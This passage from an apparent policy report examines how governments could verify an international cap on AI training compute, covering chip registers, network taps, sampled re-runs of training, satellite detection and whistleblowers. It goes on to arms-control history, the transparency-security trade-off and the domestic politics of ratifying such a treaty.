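A pod can also train a model on its own. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. The limit on connections would therefore not be enough to enforce the MIRI draft's ceiling, and inspectors would need smaller pods or some other check inside each one. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a single pod would need more than six years to exceed it.

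Inspectors could also monitor the data passing between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes "network taps", devices that would copy this data and test whether it matched the work the operator had declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. Both governments would have to examine the devices first, because the taps could also be used to steal a developer's data.

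Power meters and similar sensors reveal less. Training and running a model tend to draw power in different patterns, and experiments have had some success telling workloads apart this way. But a government could disguise one as the other if it accepted some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while they record the sensor readings from permitted work. The inspectors would then watch only the sensors and ask to see the code again if the readings changed.

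Other checks would rely on the chips themselves. A chip can be designed to start only if its software carries an approved signature, to keep a protected log of its work, or to stop when a licence expires. A regulator could require evidence of the owner's compliance before renewing the licence. Some features of this kind already exist, mainly to protect customers' data. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing.

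The obstacle is that each side would have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies. A Chinese official might suspect that an American chip had a backdoor, and an American official might suspect the same of a Huawei chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could resist attack by a state afraid of being caught. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress towards such features. Even with a good design, new chips would take over a year to make up most of the world's computing power.

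A possible shortcut is to put a small computer beside each AI chip and seal the two in a box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The small computer would monitor the chip or control which other chips it could communicate with. It could be much simpler than the AI chip, so both governments would find it easier to inspect. Engineers could also fit it to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to five years.

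Manufacturers could also make chips that run models but cannot train them. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart noted a growing market for chips specialised in running models, including those made by Groq. These chips would probably be inefficient for pre-training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might still use them. A chip meant to reassure inspectors would have to be designed to make training impractical.

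If none of these methods gave enough assurance at a site, the MIRI draft would require the site's owner to turn the chips off. Inspectors can easily check that chips are off, but the owner would also lose all lawful uses of them.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. An inspector who reruns the training from one saved copy with the same data and settings should arrive at the next copy. If the results don't match, the chips may have been doing something else during that time.

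Suppose that a developer has falsified 5% of the segments between saved copies, and an inspector checks 60 segments at random. The chance of missing the false ones every time is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose, or change the records after finding out. It also assumes that every segment is equally likely to be chosen and that each choice is independent of the others. In practice an inspector would not check the same segment twice, which slightly raises the chance of finding a false one, to almost 96% if 50 of 1,000 segments are false.

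The most doubtful assumption is that re-running a segment always gives the right answer. If re-running exposed only half of the false segments, the chance of catching the developer would fall to 78%. Honest segments may also fail to match, because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation. If 1% of honest segments failed to match, an honest developer would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. Inspectors would have to accept small differences while making sure that nobody could hide real work inside them.

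Re-running a sample takes little computing power. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP had 10,000 segments, checking 60 of them would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about what two H100s can do in 90 days. Choosing where to do it is harder, because the records include the weights, the data and the code, and the developer would have to hand over almost everything of value. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a special data centre, examined by both governments, that would compare the re-run with the records and reveal only the result. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to put re-running into practice.

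Inspectors can use a sample to confirm that a declared run is genuine, but not to find a run that the developer left out of the records. They would therefore also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. They would add up the work they had verified, subtract it from what the chips could have done, and check whether the remainder was large enough for a forbidden run. In a larger data centre, the unexplained share of capacity would have to be smaller, because the same share would amount to more computing.

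| Chips in the data centre | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP as a share of 90 days' work | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 10% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | about 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | about 930 |

These figures hold if all of the data centre's work is treated as one set of records in equal segments and the operator has disguised a forbidden run as permitted work. A higher cap is easier to check. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, 100,000 chips would need only about 90 checks, because a forbidden run would take up ten times as much of their time.

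Honest operators may also struggle to account for all their computing power, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a difference five times as large as the MIRI draft's ceiling.

### Looking for undeclared sites

None of these methods would reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about. To find one, governments would rely partly on national technical means, such as satellites, which they can use without the other side's help. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment, waste heat and power lines of a large data centre. The MIRI draft, like several Cold War treaties, would forbid the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring or hide sites from it.

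Satellite images do not show what is inside a building, and other industries also use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. They expect sites with 10,000 H100s to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

Satellite detection has a serious weakness if the cap is low. About 320 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days while drawing only about 0.3 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites become reliable. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on discovering secret data centres.

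People who know about a secret site could report it. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from punishment, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. Governments could start a whistleblower programme without new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider it one of the methods closest to being ready. But they say its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

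The chance that someone reports a secret site can depend heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64% with 50 people and 18% with 10. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Inspectors could also interview researchers and technicians and look for inconsistencies in their accounts, though this works only if some of them lie badly or are willing to talk.

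The MIRI draft would allow a challenge inspection if there were good reason to suspect a site. The host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and other parties could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country could receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for this part of the draft, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. After a veto, the other government would still not know what was in the building, though the veto would look suspicious and that government could treat it as grounds for leaving the agreement.

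### Why a fixed cap weakens

Even if everyone obeyed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, models trained under it would probably keep improving as algorithms became more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a permitted run two years from now would match a run today that uses nine times as much compute.

To keep models at today's level, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. Such a run needs about 36 H100s for 90 days, compared with 320 for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. After a little over four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ run with less than 10²² FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

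The threefold rate may not continue. Under a cap, researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest models, which might slow them down. But companies that could not build bigger models would have more reason to build efficient ones. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

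Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the cap regularly. The experts would give new models a broad set of tests and lower the cap when a model matched earlier results with less computation. They would need a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This could only work if governments agreed to accept the experts' decisions in advance, or at least quickly afterwards. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction.

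Scher and colleagues' draft would also control or ban research that makes general AI models much more capable or cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. To check this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and probably harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and concede that a small project on ordinary computers might escape notice.

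Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many sites. Today they usually keep the chips for a large run close together because the chips exchange so much data. Newer methods let distant groups of chips exchange updates less often. If these methods become efficient enough, sites that are each too small to attract attention could together carry out a forbidden run. Limits on the connections between chips would also become less useful.

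Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that a training run can be spread across data centres with very little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest that sites with only hundreds of chips may need monitoring. The MIRI draft counts chips that work together over a network as one group and bans research into training outside monitored facilities. Its 16-chip limit is so low partly because training could be spread across small sites.

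A cap on the main training run also leaves room to improve a model afterwards. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. Those copies can't be recalled, so the draft instead limits further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 32 H100s for 90 days.

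The limit on post-training would be harder to check than the one on main training runs, because post-training involves fewer chips and some of it looks much like ordinary use. For example, when a developer trains a model on mathematics, the chips spend much of their time producing answers for software to mark. People can also get better results by giving a model better instructions or more time to work on each answer. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the draft does not count them as training, and no cap on training would prevent them.

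### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 are the most specific, and cover both design and installation. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

| Method | What the host state must allow | Estimated time |
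|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Disclosure of ownership and sales | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Visits to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Changes to network equipment, and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Sensors matched to known work | Sensors and temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Secure chips or added devices | 2–4 years |
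| Re-running samples of training | Full records and a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Sealed computer beside each chip | Physical access to fit it | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, who give no such date in their main findings, think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. They also think that states could probably get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

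Most of this disagreement is about inspectors' access. Scher and Thiergart count on inspectors to make up for missing technology, if necessary by reading the code running on the chips. Harack and colleagues assume that some chips will be doing secret work for armies and intelligence agencies, and that a treaty may have to cover those chips too. If so, inspectors could not realistically read the code, and governments would have to wait for devices that can check the work without revealing it.

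The reports also differ on how much governments can learn without each other's help. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, including national intelligence, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. Harack and colleagues think national intelligence can show the broad shape of another country's AI programme, such as its investment in chips and power, but is of limited use for finding out what the chips compute.

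Baker and colleagues also address an easier problem than the MIRI draft does, because they consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about that size, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below it, so their confidence in the six layers does not apply to the MIRI draft's ceiling.

Checking a limit on training would require research, staff and hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect the research for a method that still needs some new technology to take fewer than 200 experts about a year, but they say that putting many of the methods into practice would take thousands of people. Harack and colleagues expect major investment in monitoring hardware and in the shared data centre. Baker and colleagues say governments might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough. If a monitoring device cost 1% of the price of an H100, or about $300, fitting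 one to each of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips would cost about $6 billion. Replacing the chips would cost far more, so a method that works with existing chips has a large advantage even if it is less thorough.

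## How verification requirements decide which limits are possible

A government may refuse an inspection method that works well, because inspectors who can catch cheating may also learn secrets that would help a rival. This problem, called the transparency-security trade-off, helps explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. It also makes some limits on AI training much easier to agree on than others.

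### Two conditions for a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the trade-off with a model of two rival states. State A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as starting a war or an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to pay for a secret weapons programme that may or may not succeed. A may detect the programme, and is more likely to if B has admitted inspectors.

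A deal that depends on inspectors has to meet two conditions. If party A inspects party B, A's chance of catching a violation must be high enough that B does better by complying. The inspectors also must not learn so much that A would rather break the deal and use the information against B. If they might learn that much, B is safer keeping them out.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they satisfy the model's exact conditions. Suppose the dispute is worth 1 point a round, and both states value each round 10% less than the one before, so it is worth 10 points in total. Without a deal, they enter an arms race that wastes 1 point and leaves A with 5 and B with 4. Each round, the secret programme reduces B's payoff by 0.2 points and has a 10% chance of success. Success would raise B's share to 9.

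One round of cheating gives B a 10% chance of gaining 5 points, which is worth 0.45 after the discount. Subtracting the cost leaves a temptation of 0.25. But B would also risk its reward for complying. That reward can be at most 1 point, the amount the arms race would have wasted, or 0.9 after the discount. B loses it if the programme succeeds, because A will then see the weapons, or if the programme fails and A catches B. If p is A's chance of catching B in a round, cheating does not pay when

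0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9p) ≥ 0.25

so p has to be at least 20%.

The other condition limits what inspectors may learn. B can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth about 4.3 points to B. A deal must give B at least that much, so at most 5.7 points are left for A. Since A would get 5 from an arms race without inspections, the inspectors' information must be worth no more than about 0.7 points to A.

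Now suppose A's satellites give it only a 10% chance of catching B, so A needs inspectors. The table shows what happens if each additional 10 percentage points of detection also gives A information that would help A and hurt B in an arms race.

| Value to A of the information | Least monitoring that deters B | Most monitoring that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20% | 100% |
| 0.2 points | 23% | 46% |
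| 0.8 points | 98% | 19% |

If the information is worth 0.2 points, the two states could agree on any chance of detection between 23% and 46%. If it is worth 0.8 points, no level of monitoring meets both conditions. The minimum chance of detection rises from row to row because inspections leave B weaker in an arms race, which makes new weapons more valuable to it.

The top row illustrates that a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections reveal only whether B is cheating. B can then safely accept as much monitoring as A needs. This assumes that enough inspectors could catch almost any cheating, which is doubtful for small groups of AI chips. The model also assumes that the two states can divide whatever they save by avoiding an arms race. A government that cares mainly about winning the AI race might not accept any division.

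### The historical evidence

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, and Saddam Hussein's government repeatedly obstructed them. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and also protected Saddam. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

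Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so rivals could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were, which the head of its navy department called the "bareness of the cupboard". The British feared that France would then stop trusting their promise to defend it.

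The means of checking can also determine what a treaty limits. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and some American officials privately disliked it too. By the time of the SALT agreements, satellites could count missile silos but could not see the missiles inside. Coe and Vaynman point out that the negotiators therefore limited launchers instead of missiles.

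This evidence shows fairly well that governments worry about the trade-off, but it is weaker support for the claim that the trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, so it would have had reason to reject a freeze, even one without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that arming better inspection could have prevented.

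They also argue that domestic opponents cause so much trouble only because the trade-off prevents inspections strict enough to satisfy them. But some opponents have other motives. The Pentagon officials who shaped the ABM Treaty cared more about keeping American technology free of limits than about catching Soviet cheating. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

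### What an inspector could learn from a data centre

Civilian uses make a technology harder to inspect. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article (Daley, 2026), illustrates this with an example from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places AI between the two because a big data centre is as easy to find as a silo, but the same chips may serve companies, scientists and intelligence agencies.

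A model's weights are probably the most valuable secret in a data centre, and those of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would fit on a portable drive that an inspector could carry out. A country that stole them would have a frontier model without training one, so it could gain from a cap on training while obeying it.

Training methods are a less obvious secret than model weights. Under a cap in FLOP, developers can still compete by getting more out of each operation, so the cap makes efficient methods more valuable and their theft more damaging. Inspectors could also remember a method more easily than a list of weights, so searching them as they leave would not be enough to protect it.

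Inspectors might also learn about military work without reading any code. Daley thinks they could find out how quickly a state can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Records that look harmless may become revealing when analysts combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A government has to consider what a rival could infer in ten years, with better AI, from data the rival stores today.

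Declaring the locations of the largest commercial data centres would reveal little, because satellites and journalists have already found most of them. But Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are, because an enemy could use that information to plan an attack, including a cyberattack in peacetime. They suggest putting some military chips in sealed, monitored containers that could be moved to undisclosed places, so that inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not exactly where they were.

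The United States and China would have different things to hide. Most American data centres belong to private companies, and the press covers them constantly, so inspectors would learn relatively little about the American state. They might learn a lot about the methods that keep American companies ahead. China could lose more from a simple count of chips. If inspectors found smuggled Nvidia chips, Washington could trace the dealers and tighten its export controls. China would then have less computing power because it had been honest, which is the kind of exploitation the model's second condition rules out.

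### Ways of revealing less

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without showing anyone the code. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every step of a training run and combine into a single certificate.

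These proofs take a lot of computation to produce, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that they are too inefficient for runs on this scale. A proof that needs less computation can show that a finished model reaches a claimed score on examples an auditor chooses, but not how much computing was used to train the model. Even a perfect proof about a declared run would not help an auditor detect undeclared runs.

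Even yes-or-no answers can reveal information when there are many of them. If 500 data centres each gave one answer a week, inspectors would receive 26,000 answers a year. If those answers showed that a group of sites had suddenly stopped ordinary commercial work, inspectors might suspect a new military project.

Another approach is to use simple equipment that both sides can examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short code, or hash, for all data entering or leaving a data centre, along with the time. The hash does not reveal the data, but changing the data later would produce a different hash. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

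Harack and colleagues think that governments might design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months. That is optimistic, and they admit that many questions remain about using network devices at scale. Still, the devices would be much quicker to introduce than new features in the chips. They can also be made with older manufacturing methods, so the two governments could produce them together.

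A third party could also inspect each country and report only whether it was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would avoid the trade-off completely if both sides trusted the inspectors to be impartial and to keep secrets. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust inspectors. Neutral AI experts are also scarce, since many of the people who understand frontier training work for American or Chinese companies. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would need fewer trusted people, but somebody would still have to host and guard it.

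Daley's standard of "filterability" requires equipment and procedures that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and it requires that the inspected country be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they do not need is not enough. Daley says that whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture. These safeguards are most promising for weights and methods, which equipment can keep hidden. They do less to hide the timing and scale of a country's AI projects, because those are close to what an inspector needs to know.

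### Reciprocal warning

Daley proposes that the United States and China begin by agreeing to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts and to let the other side monitor it. Large runs would remain legal, and only undeclared ones would break the agreement. A joint technical office would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

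Inspectors would still have to rule out hidden runs, which is the hardest part of checking a cap. But cheating would be less tempting, because the other side is still training its own models and a hidden run gives a smaller lead. In the numerical example, if a successful hidden run raised B's share to 7 points instead of 9, the temptation would fall from 0.25 to 0.07, and A's satellites would be enough without inspectors.

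The agreement is attractive only if neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. Daley accepts that a leading government hoping for a lasting monopoly would lose by giving warning. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI suggests that some American officials may think this way.

Inspectors also have to discover a hidden run before the developer finishes the model and copies it, or the warning will come too late to prevent anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals for chips that would start a large run only after every party had signed its approval electronically. This would prevent late discovery on declared chips, but it would also let each government block the other's projects, which would make it much closer to a cap than to a warning.

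Better monitoring may not bring agreement closer. Daley expects governments to release less data as AI gets better at extracting secrets from it. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home can use to demand stricter inspections. Stricter inspections then make governments more worried about spying. He would slow this cycle by having the two countries test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, so that new demands for access have to be based on tested evidence.

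### Comparing possible agreements

In this table, the times for incident notices, exchanging test methods and a research ban are rough judgements. The other times draw on estimates by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues.

| Agreement | What the other side must observe | What this could expose | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious incidents | Whether a country reported incidents that later came to light | Weaknesses in its models and networks | Months |
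| Shared safety testing | That the model under test is the one in use | Test methods, and perhaps the model itself | Months to exchange methods, years to test a rival's model securely |
| Declarations of chips | Serial numbers, sales records and sites | Total computing power, military sites, smuggled chips | Under 1 year |
| Advance notice of large runs | What every large group of chips is computing | Timing and scale of AI projects | Under 1 year with very open access, about 5 years if secrets must be safe |
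| Cap on training | The same, for every group of chips able to break the cap | The same, and perhaps weights and methods | Similar, but longer for a low cap |
| Ban on research | What researchers in companies and universities are working on | Most unpublished work, and researchers' private lives | Interviews within a year or so, no reliable method in sight |

Nobody can verify that a country has reported every incident, but this matters little if both countries want help with the incidents they do report. A good record of reporting is not evidence that a cap on training would work, because a country gains much less by hiding an accident than by hiding a training run.

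Shared testing is hard because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, a country would need to know it was testing the right model, and each side would have to protect its secrets from the other. Some chips can already run software approved by both sides while keeping each side's data hidden from the other, but they may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. The tests are also still crude. If countries instead exchange testing methods and each tests its own models, they avoid most of these problems, but each has to trust the other's results.

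A high cap on training compute is easier to verify than a low one. Satellites could easily miss a site big enough to break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but breaking a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. A low cap also makes cheating more rewarding, because one hidden run above it can produce a model far better than any legal one. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less.

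As a result, the caps that are easiest to verify do the least to reduce the danger. A cap near the size of today's largest runs would stop further growth in scale but still allow almost all current training. The MIRI draft's cap would restrict far more, but it would need the most intrusive inspections. A government that rejects those inspections may still accept a higher cap.

### Is an imperfectly checked limit worthless?

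Sceptics such as Dodge and Hochberg oppose an AI treaty because it would be hard to verify. In outline, they argue that if governments cannot fully verify a limit, one of them could cheat without anyone knowing, and therefore would. Cheating would give it a decisive advantage, so honest governments would be better off without the limit.

Some cheating on an agreement to limit AI training could escape notice, as it could under nearly every treaty. When George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, asked senators to approve the INF Treaty in 1988, he told them there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

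A government may comply even when cheating might succeed. In the numerical example, a 20% chance of detection in each round was enough to deter B. A real government may be more reckless than B, or may doubt that anyone would punish it. NIPP (2026), the institute that published Dodge and Hochberg's paper, argues that the US government is slow to respond to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, better detection would deter cheating less than it does in the model.

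The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, is the strongest example of a treaty that a government broke because it could. The Soviet Union secretly ran a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

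Yet this huge violation did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. President Nixon had given up American germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty, because he thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Harack and colleagues say that the great powers accepted a treaty without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The convention did not stop the Soviets, but the United States gave up little by joining it. The same reasoning would apply to a rule on AI that a country would follow anyway, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but not to a low cap on training, where one hidden run might give a country a large advantage.

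A government that cheats on a limit has to keep its project small, hide its power supply and choose its staff for loyalty, so it progresses more slowly than it could in the open. The last claim, that honest governments would be better off without any limit, does not account for the faster progress a rival could make if it were free to train. Honest governments lose from an imperfect limit only if what they give up by complying outweighs the setback to the cheat. They can reduce the loss by keeping chips and trained staff ready in case the agreement fails, though this also shortens everyone's breakout time.

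The argument is therefore wrong as a general rule but fairly strong against a low cap with weak inspection. It is also no reason to reject chip declarations or incident notices, which can be useful even when incomplete.

### Why the germ weapons treaty still has no inspectors

Several governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention after the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman cite historians who found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its research on defences against germ weapons. It did so even though it by then knew the scale of the Soviet programme.

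In July 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, as they are for 0.8 points in the model's table, where the safest level of monitoring for B is far below the level that would deter it.

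Export controls were another obstacle. Daley notes that negotiators argued about them, and that some countries saw them as a barrier to their own industries. Better instruments would not have settled that dispute, and a perfect monitoring device would not resolve the similar disagreement between China and the United States about chips.

Harack and colleagues write that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Waiting was reasonable for chemical weapons, an old technology that changed slowly. It would be a poor model for AI if the danger arrived before verification was possible.

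### Pausing before the checks are ready

Governments may want a pause soon after an alarming accident, but Harack and colleagues think confidential checks on data centres would take about five years of serious effort to develop. Waiting would also make verification harder, because algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, after five years a developer could match a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 13 H100s instead of 3,200.

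Governments could start sooner if they let inspectors count chips, stay in the largest data centres and watch owners switch machines off. But this approach exposes the most secrets, and does so before the two governments have had much time to build trust. It is most realistic for a pause on only the very largest training runs, because few sites could carry them out and inspectors could skip small and military data centres.

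A short pause also needs less checking than a long one. During a three-month pause, a participant that cheated could gain at most about three months on its rivals, and probably less because it would have to hide its work. A two-year pause would give it eight times as long. Governments could therefore begin with a short, crudely checked pause and extend it only as better monitoring came into use.

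The idea of matching limits to inspection dates back to at least 1959, when the Soviet Union proposed disarmament in stages, with inspections becoming more intrusive as the weapons disappeared. Its diplomats argued that a country had more to fear from inspectors while it was still armed. For AI, the stages might be chip declarations, then a pause on the largest training runs, then a lower cap. But each stage would need a new decision, so either government could stop at the one that suited it best.

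If a pause on AI training without verification fails, it might also discredit a better agreement a few years later, much as the collapse of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 made the Senate more opposed to a test ban.

Governments can shorten the delay by preparing before they agree on any limit. They could keep AI chips away from secret military equipment, so that inspections would expose fewer secrets, and start building monitoring devices now. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules on large-scale AI would need much the same information about models, data and code, so this work would be useful whatever limit governments chose. As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested ways to detect nuclear explosions long before there was a complete test ban. But that work took two decades, and Daley argues that AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

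The delay also suits a government that wants no limit. It can say it supports a pause once the technology is ready and then do little to develop it, much as the United States in 1955 put its disarmament offers on hold to study inspection. A government that really is waiting for better checks should be willing to pay for the research, let a rival's engineers examine the devices, and say in advance what result would be good enough.

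## How domestic politics shapes what leaders can promise

A leader who wants to limit AI training and has found a way to verify the limit still needs people at home to accept it. In the United States, those people include members of Congress and, in practice, the companies that would have to stop training. China's leaders do not face contested elections, but they have to deal with ministries, provinces and companies with their own interests.

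### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Each leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and, at the other, with the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose consent the leader needs at home. A leader's win-set is all the agreements that these domestic groups would accept, and two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

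Suppose a president and a foreign rival are choosing between three caps on training. The president's companies have more chips, so she prefers a high cap, and the rival prefers a low one. Both prefer any of the three to no agreement, which is worth 0 points to each. The points are only for illustration.

| Cap (FLOP) | Value to the president | Value to the rival | President's legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
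| 10²⁴ | 1 | 3 | rejects |
| 10²⁵ | 2 | 2 | accepts |
| 10²⁶ | 3 | 1 | accepts |

Suppose also that the rival makes the final offer. If only the two leaders mattered, the rival would offer a cap of 10²⁴ and the president would take it, because 1 point is better than 0. But her legislature would reject that cap, so the rival would get nothing by offering it. The rival's best offer is now 10²⁵, so opposition at home gives the president 2 points instead of 1. Putnam took this idea from Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to make a concession.

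The same opposition can prevent a deal. If the legislature also rejected 10²⁵, only 10²⁶ would be left, and the rival's own government might refuse a cap that high. The negotiations would then fail, although both leaders would have preferred any of the three caps to no deal.

The rival also has to believe what the president says about the legislature, and every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate how difficult the legislature is. Let q be the rival's estimate of the probability that the legislature would reject a cap of 10²⁴, and suppose that a rejection ends the talks. Offering 10²⁴ is then worth 3(1 − q) to the rival, and offering 10²⁵ is worth 2. The rival will hold out for the lower cap whenever q is below 1/3. A president with a stubborn legislature and a reputation for bluffing could therefore lose a deal that both governments wanted.

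Putnam also distinguishes leaders who break a promise on purpose from those who cannot deliver it, and he calls the second case involuntary defection. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II strategic arms treaty in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty. A government that expects the other side to be unable to deliver has less reason to make painful concessions.

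### The American routes to a commitment

An American president can commit the country in several ways, one of which is a treaty. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators who vote to consent to it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that November's elections left Democrats with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January 2027, a treaty would need at least 11 votes from outside the party if every senator voted, and more if any Democrat opposed it. The president would have to satisfy roughly the eleventh most sympathetic Republican, who might insist on inspections that China would refuse.

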